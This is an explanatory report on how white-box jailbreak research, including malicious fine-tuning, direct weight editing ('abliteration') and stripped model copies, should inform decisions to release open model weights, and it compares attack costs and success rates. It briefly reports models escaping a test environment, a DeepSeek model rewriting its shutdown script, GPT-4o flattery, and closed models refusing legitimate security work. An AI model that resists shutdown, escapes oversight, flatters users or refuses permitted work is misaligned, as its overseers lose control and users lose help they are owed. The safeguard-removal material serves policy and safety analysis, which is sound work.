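# How white-box jailbreak research should shape decisions about releasing model weights

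## Weights, safeguards and kinds of access

After training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, a developer has to decide how other people can use it. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through a hosted service, give access to a limited group such as outside auditors or a few trusted customers, or post the model on a public website. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, while a closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer controls.

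The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to a model. They range from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one released with its training data and code and no restrictions on use. Most models that newspapers call "open source" do not reach the most open level, because their developers publish the parameters but withhold the data and training code. A company can also offer different levels of access at the same time. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the start-up Thinking Machines published its model Inkling in full, offered customers a hosted service for customising it, and withheld the parameters of a smaller version until it had finished testing.

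There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a public download lets people without that money study it, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. Closed models can also refuse legitimate work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts how Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, investigated a break-in in July 2026 by two OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment. The closed models its staff tried first refused much of the work. The case against publishing is mostly about what happens to a model's safeguards, which depends on what the download contains.

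### What a download contains

A language model is a very long calculation that turns input text into output text. The numbers that govern the calculation are its weights, or parameters, and training consists of adjusting them until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train. Its parameters fit in a 60.8-gibibyte file that anyone with a decent internet connection can copy, and the model runs on a single high-end graphics chip. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about what an ordinary laptop has.

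A model's weights contain both what it learned and its tendency to refuse requests. Before training the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of their training text so that they would learn less of it. Both measures are model-level safeguards, which are part of the weights and are included when someone downloads them. System-level safeguards are protections that a host runs around the model, such as filters on requests and answers or bans on abusive accounts, and they are not included in the download. OpenAI published a model card for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems around the models, and it warned that some of them will have to recreate the protections in OpenAI's own products.

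A developer can release a filter with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think such tools are valuable to release, but say that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly concludes that rules on who may use a model and controls on its inputs and outputs cannot bind someone who runs the weights directly.

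Models differ in how much of their protection stays with the host when the weights are downloaded, and few public measurements exist. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model that tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Downloaders would get the model without those guardrails. The test measured misbehaviour that the model initiated itself, so the gap for deliberate misuse could be wider or narrower. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, addressed this difference in a policy summary of 3 December 2026. The company assesses hosted service and public download separately, and tests every candidate for download with the service-side guardrails off, according to Liu Xiaojie's (刘晓洁) *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*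 (2026). The policy's standing is a little uncertain because the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, as the news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

A safeguard that a skilled user can remove may still be worth having. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open releases, compares two downloads of the same model, one with default safeguards and one with almost none. The safeguards deter some opportunistic misusers, people who would try something harmful if it were easy, but they also somewhat hinder defenders with honest purposes. If the two releases are otherwise alike, the safeguarded one is better whenever the misuse it deters outweighs the hindrance to defenders. Determined attackers hardly affect the comparison because they can remove the safeguards.

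### Three ways to reach a model

Most people use a model through API access, which means sending inputs to a hosted interface and receiving outputs. Users with only this access can change only what they send. They cannot see the weights or the internal activity that produced an answer, and they often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The developer can log requests, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts, tighten a filter for every user at once, and withdraw the model itself. In April 2025, as Casper and colleagues recount, outside evaluation found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

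Fine-tuning through an API falls between prompting a model and downloading its weights. The customer supplies new examples, and the host trains the model further on them. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of sample requests and ideal answers, OpenAI updates the model's weights to produce similar outputs, and the customer uses the altered model through the same interface as before. The customer therefore changes the weights without seeing them. The host can check both the training examples and the finished model. Microsoft scans the examples and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. If a harmful model passes these checks, the host can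 still withdraw it, because it holds the only copy.

These checks can miss things. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how further training undoes a model's safeguards used this kind of service. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* therefore goes too far in stating that threats from modified weights apply only to open-weight models, although it is right that only someone who downloads the weights can modify them freely. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop taking new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Google still documents a similar service for its Gemini models in Google Cloud's *Tuning API*.

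Someone who holds a model's weights has white-box access, which means they can access the weights and internal activity as well as the inputs and outputs. They can run the model offline as often as they like, without anyone monitoring failed attempts. Most importantly, they can tamper with it. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity, including fine-tuning and direct edits made without training. Malicious fine-tuning is further training meant to remove refusals or make the model better at harmful tasks. A stripped model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This affects how much skill misuse requires, because one competent person can strip a model and share it with any number of people who could not have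 done it themselves.

Attackers can also use white-box access without changing the weights. They can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares, so releasing one model's weights can affect the safety of models that stay closed. Bengio and colleagues point out that these weaknesses are harder to find through the closed model itself, where the provider controls and monitors what people try.

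After releasing a model's weights, a developer keeps control mainly through legal terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads the company's weights, and it also covers modified versions. But a company can't act on a breach until it learns of it, and it can't see what people do with the model on their own computers. The public download count may be its best information about use. The company can publish a corrected model, but users don't have to install it.

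### What an attack success rate leaves out

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to help with a request its safeguards should make it refuse. The attack may use wording alone or involve tampering with the model. Researchers usually score it by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it obtains the forbidden help, as judged by a stated grader, which may be a person or another model.

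An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how many attempts it covers. Bengio and colleagues reproduce ten-attempt success rates for a related kind of attack, in which hostile instructions reach a model through material it reads. Suppose a single attempt works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten works is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures describe the same attack, so a reader who sees 10% without knowing that it applies to a single attempt could easily mistake a weak safeguard for a strong one.

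A deeper trouble is that complying with a request is different from being able to fulfil it. Take two invented models and 100 requests for help with some dangerous technical task. Under attack, model A complies with 90 of them, but it learned almost nothing about the subject and only one in a hundred of its answers is any use. Model B complies with only 10, but it knows the subject well and eight in ten of its answers are sound. What an attacker gets is the product of the two rates:

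- Model A: 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 useful answers
- Model B: 10 × 0.80 = 8 useful answers

Model A's attack success rate is nine times Model B's, but it gives about a ninth as much help. If someone downloads both models and removes their refusals without changing the knowledge stored in them, Model A goes from 0.9 useful answers to 1, and Model B goes from 8 to 80. Model B's reassuring 10% attack success rate depended on refusals that tampering could remove, and didn't measure how much harmful knowledge the model contained.

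OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b is a real case somewhat like model A. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful biological and cyber tasks to simulate an attacker. It concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability under its own safety framework. On this evidence, even a reliable jailbreak of the model would have unlocked less harmful capability than its success rate suggested. It would be rash to assume the same of other models or to rely too heavily on one company's threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model at the time on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. The best models on that test, some of them open-weight, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

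An accurate answer to a harmful request leads to harm only if someone wants to use it and has the materials and skill to do so. It adds to the risk only if it gives them something they couldn't have got elsewhere, which is the idea behind marginal risk. An attack success rate measures how well a model's refusals hold up, which is worth knowing, but it is a poor proxy for danger because it doesn't measure any of these conditions.

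### A decision that runs one way

OpenAI is due to remove the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, and customers will then be unable to call it through the ordinary service. OpenAI cannot retire gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it published that model's weights on 5 August 2025. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Hugging Face could take down its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think such a removal would stop many casual misusers, but anyone who had stored the weights or posted them elsewhere would still have them.

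A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it cannot take them back. Publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous is therefore a permanent mistake, whereas withholding a safe one deprives researchers and users of some months of benefit and can be reversed. Withholding is not always the better choice, since those lost benefits are real and many models are too weak to do much damage in anyone's hands. But because publication is permanent, careless testing before release is a more serious mistake. The safeguards in a downloaded copy stay as they were on the day of publication while methods of attack keep improving, so the decision to publish depends on a guess about what strangers will be able to do to the model years later.

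*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for more choices than open or closed, recommends that developers tie releases to "concrete, testable safety criteria". Research on white-box attacks could supply such criteria because it shows what people can do to a model once they have its weights. But its most common result is a success rate, which is an incomplete measure, and researchers have shown repeatedly that determined users can remove refusals. If a developer already expects someone to remove its model's refusals, how should one more successful attack change the decision to publish the weights?

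## Four views on what jailbreak results should mean for a release

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to publish a model's weights, an outside researcher reports a new white-box attack that gets the model to comply with 95 of 100 forbidden requests. People have defended at least four responses. The developer could disregard the result, because it should have assumed from the start that the safeguards would fail. It could ask what those 95 answers add to the help anyone can already get. It could decide that the model has failed a test it needed to pass, or it could give the model to a smaller group first and wait. Few people hold only one of these views. OpenAI relied on two of them when it released gpt-oss and hoped that a third would prove workable later.

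### Assuming the safeguards are gone

Before gpt-oss, developers usually estimated the harm an open-weight model could do by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal tests give some useful signal but have "one key flaw", which is that they study the model as released, while an attacker who holds the weights can modify it. OpenAI therefore maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss itself and tested the result. On one of its biology tests, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, so the score didn't measure what the model knew. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline.

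It was also realistic to expect people to remove the refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release.

Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI take the same reasoning further in their joint guidance, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They say the developer of a closed model can assess it as customers will use it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, but the developer of an open-weight model has to assess "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning the most that a well-resourced group could get out of them with further training. They call worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before release. They also conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous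 at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one, because developers can't screen or monitor the people who use open weights.

On this view, the 95% result should not matter, because the developer should already have planned for 100%. A new attack would matter only if it drew out more harmful capability than the developer's own worst-case test had found.

Taken strictly, this view means that a good refusal score should have no bearing on a developer's decision to publish a model. Neither OpenAI nor the Concordia and Z.AI team goes quite that far. Tse and colleagues estimate the risk that remains after release partly from how well safety training would survive further training. Refusals that deter casual misusers are still worth building into the released model, but they are a poor reason to call a dangerous model safe.

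Nobody can observe the worst case, so a "worst-case" result is only the worst that one team managed in the time it had. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which is more than most attackers have. They still list several ways their attempt may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools. The weights will also still be available when better methods exist.

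### Counting only the added risk

Releasing a model with no safeguards would add little danger if everyone already had one just like it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of this idea. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies such as web search.

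Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst first names a specific threat and the people who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. On its own, though, it can't show that open models add to the risk.

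The method leads to different conclusions for different harms. In February 2024 the team judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and victims had already come forward.

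The judgement about software is now dated. In April 2026, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks without human guidance. An open model with that ability would need a new analysis. Kapoor and colleagues had written that the risk would change as models and defences improved.

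Kapoor and colleagues say their method is "not a complete framework for making release decisions", because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of withholding a model, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The paper therefore doesn't support a rule that a developer may release a breakable model whenever people can get equal help elsewhere.

Developers have come closer to using the rule. One of OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss was whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Thinking Machines Lab asked a similar question about Inkling but calls a reassuring answer "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing harmful capability easier to use.

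The developer with the 95% attack would now ask how much the 95 answers add to what people can already get. If someone has already posted a model of equal ability with its safeguards removed, the answers may add very little. If the only comparable models are closed, their effect depends on how well those models resist jailbreaks, so every new jailbreak of a closed model makes publishing an open one look less risky. Kapoor and colleagues accept this logic and cite the failures of API safeguards to warn analysts against assuming that closed models are safe.

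Assuming that a closed model's safeguards will fail can also mislead. In its biology tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that didn't refuse, as an upper bound on what someone could get by jailbreaking o3. If o3's safeguards stop most people, that comparison understates gpt-oss's added risk.

Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI also argues that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk" in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI found Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. The existence of a capable closed model that refuses such tasks is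 therefore weak evidence that help with them is already available.

Wallace and colleagues hold that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release looks like a big step. Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI's comparison rested on "a moving target", and that OpenAI made it under its own internal rules with no outside oversight.

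### Making release depend on lasting safeguards

If models keep improving, a developer that judges only capability will eventually have to stop publishing strong ones, while one that looks only at added risk can publish almost anything once a competitor has done so first. Lasting safeguards would help avoid both outcomes. A very capable model could still be of little use to an attacker if its refusals survive tampering, or if it never learned the dangerous material and is hard to teach it. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" danger level, and that safe releases will then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

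Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, come nearest to making such evidence a condition of release. In *Beyond the Binary* they write that developers should open models only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated", and that if "a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all". They accept that this could leave most of the world without access to the strongest models. One of their reasons for this rule is that the present arrangement is arbitrary, since one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing.

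However, a model can meet their condition without lasting safeguards if it is too weak to do much harm. They describe tamper-resistant training and the deliberate removal of dangerous knowledge as promising but early-stage. In their later opinion article, they say it is "far too early to dismiss their efficacy", which is an argument for funding the research but not a claim that the safeguards work.

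Casper and colleagues want more work on tamper resistance and more tests of models under tampering, but they never say that passing such tests should qualify a model for release. They hold that people with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make this onerous. They aren't sure that even this is achievable, since an attack that takes thousands of training steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Four of them (Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and Henderson) also co-wrote the 2024 paper on marginal risk. Wanting stronger safeguards is consistent with insisting on asking how much risk a release adds.

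Governments could pay developers to build lasting safeguards where no rule requires them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin wants guardrails that users "cannot easily" remove. Hedlin argues against simply withholding models because most of the capable open ones are already Chinese, and people will download what is available if American developers don't release their own.

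Under this view, the 95% attack shows that the safeguard failed a required test, and the developer should hold the model back until it has a better one. White-box research matters more under this view than under any other, because only someone with the weights can test whether a safeguard survives an attacker who has them. One successful attack refutes a claim that a safeguard lasts, while a failed attack shows only that particular testers, using particular methods, didn't succeed. Tse and colleagues warn that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Since nobody can prove that a safeguard will withstand methods that don't exist yet, a usable version of the condition would probably have to specify the minimum money, skill and time an attacker would need to get past it.

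### Widening access as the evidence allows

Thinking Machines, whose Inkling release the previous section described, wants developers to decide how open to be one step at a time. At each step, a developer should pick "the most open option the evidence supports", then use what it learns from that release to plan the next. The evidence has to cover the model, including what happens if someone removes its guardrails, and the world it will enter, including whether organisations have patched their systems and learned to detect attacks. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might therefore become publishable later, with the same weights, if defences improve.

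The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It suggests intermediate steps such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own computers, and early access for vetted defenders. It adds that these steps must move quickly, or defenders will be studying a model that newer ones have already overtaken.

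Others accept much of this. Tse and colleagues say it is often more useful to ask which release channel is appropriate, and *Beyond the Binary* proposes sharing some models only with researchers who have verified credentials, much as medical databases are shared. On this view, the 95% attack would be a reason to pause at the current stage and find out more, but it wouldn't permanently settle whether to release the model.

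Still, a developer must decide what counts as evidence before it can follow the evidence, and it needs one of the other views to do that. Thinking Machines used several of them for Inkling when it ran a fine-tuning study to estimate worst-case capability and compared the risk with that of existing open models. It is also researching whether developers can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, which it calls an active question.

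Releasing the weights is also still a large step, however many stages come before it, because a developer can learn only so much from the early ones. Monitoring customers of a hosted service shows how people misuse a model when they know the host may be watching. It shows much less about what a skilled stranger would do with the weights, unless the developer also gives testers white-box access.

### Amodei's reply to the July 2026 letter

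These arguments moved from technical papers to newspapers in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models. On 24 July, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of companies argued for open weights by comparing them to open-source software, which developers around the world could study, modify and improve, and which now supports most of the internet. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

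Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would not reduce that risk, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

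He wanted mandatory safety testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He thought the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

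Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He rejected what he read as its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was most worried about biology, where an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

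His position draws on several of the four views. He wants release to depend on test results, and he hopes for lasting protection from modular training, which is meant to confine selected capabilities to separate parts of a model so that a developer can leave those parts out of the download. But he doesn't say what result should stop a release, or whether testers should remove a model's safeguards first. These omissions matter because a model could pass a test of refusals but fail a worst-case test.

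Some readers will discount all of this because Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that such companies stand to benefit from scrutiny of open weights, and that critics including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks see a danger of regulatory capture, in which large firms use safety rules to shut out competitors. The suspicion is fair, but it also applies to companies on the other side, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on.

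### What open weights do for safety research

The letter's claim about safeguards has some support in the research literature. Kapoor and colleagues say that weights are essential for several kinds of work on security, safety and interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal activity). Others can repeat an experiment only if the model stays available, and companies regularly retire closed models. A closed model's safety measures can also block some studies. However, weights aren't enough for some research, such as finding out how a bias got into a model, which also requires the training data.

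White-box jailbreak research benefits from the release of model weights. Outsiders need the weights to test a model's tamper resistance, so much of the public evidence that open models' safeguards are easy to remove exists because developers published the weights. Tse and colleagues add that testers who hold the weights can imitate real attackers more closely, since both use the same public tools. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the public would have to rely on what companies reported about weaknesses in their own models.

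In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) makes the boldest version of this argument, because he estimates how many people a release would kill. He considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and guesses that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody releases such models and closed ones have high-quality safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. An added chance of one in a thousand each year would mean 30,000 expected deaths, and he puts the chance somewhat higher. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

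He weighs this against a roughly 30% chance that AI systems eventually escape human control, which could kill most or all people. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies fine-tune models freely, use versions that don't refuse, and study internal activity. He thinks the resulting progress, together with greater public awareness, probably outweighs the deaths. He doesn't campaign for such releases, which he calls "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He would take the opposite view of models that could greatly speed up AI research or spread and sustain themselves without human help. He also thinks imperfect safeguards are worth having, and guesses that filtering dangerous virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though a determined person could train it back in.

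Greenblatt's conclusion depends on judgements that few people can check, especially about how much safety research each release makes possible. He concedes that this benefit would be substantially lower if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. A release that adds little danger because similar weights are already public may also add little to research for the same reason.

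### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how many present risks are worth taking to avoid a later one. But much of it is about questions that evidence could help answer.

- What do white-box attacks add to fine-tuning? If cheap fine-tuning already strips every open model, one more way of doing it shouldn't change a decision to publish. If other attacks need much less skill, draw out more capability or expose weaknesses in closed models, then a worst-case test that relies on fine-tuning alone is too mild.
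- Can safeguards survive access to the weights? If they can, even for a while and at a known cost to the attacker, it makes sense to give developers credit for them. If they can't, a developer has to judge every model by what it could do without them.
- How much harder is a closed model to misuse? Where hosted safeguards stop most attackers, publishing the weights gives up real protection. Where people break them routinely, withholding the weights achieves less, and so does a period of API access before release.
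- Which baseline is right? The same model may add almost nothing compared with last month's best open model and a great deal compared with a web search or a well-guarded closed model.

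## What white-box attacks add to fine-tuning

Someone who wants help that an open-weight model refuses to give has five main ways to get it. They can reword the request, use the weights to search for an input that gets past the refusals, edit the weights without training, fine-tune the model, or download a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals. Anyone with API access can try rewording. The other routes become possible, or much harder to police, once the developer publishes the weights. A developer that already expects people to fine-tune its model needs to know whether the remaining routes make misuse cheaper, easier or more effective.

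### Five routes compared

Prompting alone can be a very effective attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes how the safety organisation FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API in May 2026. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three attacks that needed no machine-learning expertise then succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain, which left white-box access almost no room to improve the success rate. Each attack took between 15 and 150 minutes of human time, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The quickest attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

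An attacker who uses the weights to search for a jailbreak input doesn't change the model, so its abilities stay intact. But Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that tampering with a model took less computing than the leading input attacks and usually drew out more of its capabilities. The main advantage of searching for an input is that the result may also work on a similar closed model.

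Direct editing is fast. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited older and newer releases from four families of models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, plus a smaller pair. For the larger models, finding good settings for an edit took a median of 18 minutes on one GPU. Young gave each model 972 harmful requests and used an automatic judge to count the refusals. The four newer large models refused 74–90% of the requests before editing and 0.6–14% after the most effective of four editing methods for each model.

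Results varied greatly by method. One method left Google's Gemma-4-31B refusing 90% of requests, slightly more than before, while another left it refusing 0.6%. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best. Young also found no general tendency for newer models to resist editing better than older ones. Size doesn't seem to protect a model either, since *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that direct editing greatly reduced refusals in a model with 320 billion parameters.

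The evidence on fine-tuning covers more models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters with eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on internal activity. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the answers complied, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning produced scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

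The 10% limit makes those scores more meaningful. When the team dropped it for one model and maximised harmfulness alone, the model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. The model readily complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability needed to make its answers useful.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts how researchers in 2023 used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Unlike direct editing, fine-tuning can also teach a model material it never learned, but that takes suitable training data and can cost far more.

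Downloading a copy already stripped of its refusals takes the least work, and that copy may be better than one the user could make. Young tested eight edited models posted by other people, and four refused less often than Young's own best edit of the same original. A public copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 14% for Young's best version, and the public copy's average capability stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

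| Route | Access | Computing | Skill | Success | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | API | Ordinary use only | Low; 15–150 minutes of work | 98–100% of requests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Struppek and colleagues) | Almost none |
| Input search using the weights | White-box | More than tampering (Che and colleagues) | Moderate; no sourced figure | Best of five input attacks raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 24–32% to 27–39% (Che and colleagues) | None, since the weights don't change |
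| Direct editing | White-box | One graphics chip; median search of 18 minutes | Low with an automated tool | Refusals fell from 74–90% to 0.6–14% with the best method (Young) | Varies; 21 points on average in one edit (Young) |
| Fine-tuning | White-box, or limited access through a host | Under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023 | Some machine-learning experience | Harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 on all 21 models (Hossain and colleagues) | At most 10%, by the test's own limit |
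| Downloading a stripped copy | Public download | Enough to run the model | Lowest | 1.4% of requests still refused in one public copy (Young) | Within 1 point |

The routes can't be ranked by their success figures, which measure different things on different models. A fall in refusals shows that a model complies more often, a rise in exam accuracy shows that it has knowledge missing from its earlier answers, and a harmfulness score combines compliance with the quality of the answer. The row for input search also includes some attacks that didn't use the weights. The figures for computing and skill are easier to compare, and they suggest that white-box research has mostly made it quicker and easier to remove refusals that fine-tuning could already remove.

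### What a new route saves an attacker

If several routes lead to the same answers, a sensible attacker takes the cheapest, so a new attack matters only if it lowers that cheapest price. The cost of a route is

F + n·v/p

where F is the fixed cost of setting it up, n is the number of successful uses the attacker wants, v is the cost of each try and p is the success rate. An attack that works half the time needs two tries per success on average, which is why the formula divides by p. The marginal uplift of a route is the fall in the attacker's lowest cost when that route becomes available.

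Take an invented attacker who wants 1,000 successful answers and pays $1 for each try:

- Prompting has no fixed cost and works half the time, so it costs 0 + 1,000 × 1/0.5 = $2,000.
- Direct editing costs $100 to set up and then works 95% of the time, so it costs 100 + 1,000 × 1/0.95 = $1,153.
- Fine-tuning costs $1,200 to set up and also works 95% of the time, so it costs 1,200 + 1,000 × 1/0.95 = $2,253.

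Without direct editing, the attacker would choose prompting and pay $2,000. With editing, they pay $1,153, so editing has a marginal uplift of $847. Fine-tuning has no marginal uplift because it costs more than prompting. If someone posts a free stripped copy that also works 95% of the time, using it costs $1,053, and being able to edit the model no longer saves this attacker anything.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. Direct editing costs less than prompting only for someone who wants at least 106 answers, since a single answer takes about $2 of prompting. If fine-tuning cost $200 to set up instead of $1,200, the total for fine-tuning would be $1,253, and editing would save only $100. If prompting worked 98% of the time, as it did at worst on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would cost $1,020 and beat every other route, including the free copy.

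The marginal uplift from a new attack also differs from the uplift from releasing the weights. Before the release, the hypothetical attacker can only use prompting and pays $2,000. Afterwards, they can use the free stripped copy and pay $1,053. The release saves them $947, although one more editing method would then save them nothing. A developer who learns of a new attack shortly before publication could reasonably conclude that the attack changes little, but would be wrong to infer that the release changes little.

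The formula simplifies by counting every successful answer as equally useful and every try as independent, but a model may refuse some requests every time. The flat $1 per try also omits the added cost of prompting when a host bans accounts. Some people lack the skill for a route, however much they can pay. And if the model never learned the dangerous material, editing will almost never produce a useful answer, so an attacker may have to pay for fine-tuning however expensive it is.

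### Defences that block only fine-tuning

A developer that defends against only one route of attack is still exposed to attackers who can choose another. Suppose a new defence raised the fixed cost of fine-tuning in the invented case from $1,200 to $100,000. The attacker could still pay $1,153 by editing the model or $1,053 by downloading a stripped copy.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM, two defences meant to preserve a model's refusals under fine-tuning. They applied the defences to small open-weight models and attacked them without training, using direct editing, another simple attack and the two combined. A separate model judged whether the answers to three sets of harmful requests were harmful. The attacks raised the success rate from below 10% with the defence alone to between 16% and 97%.

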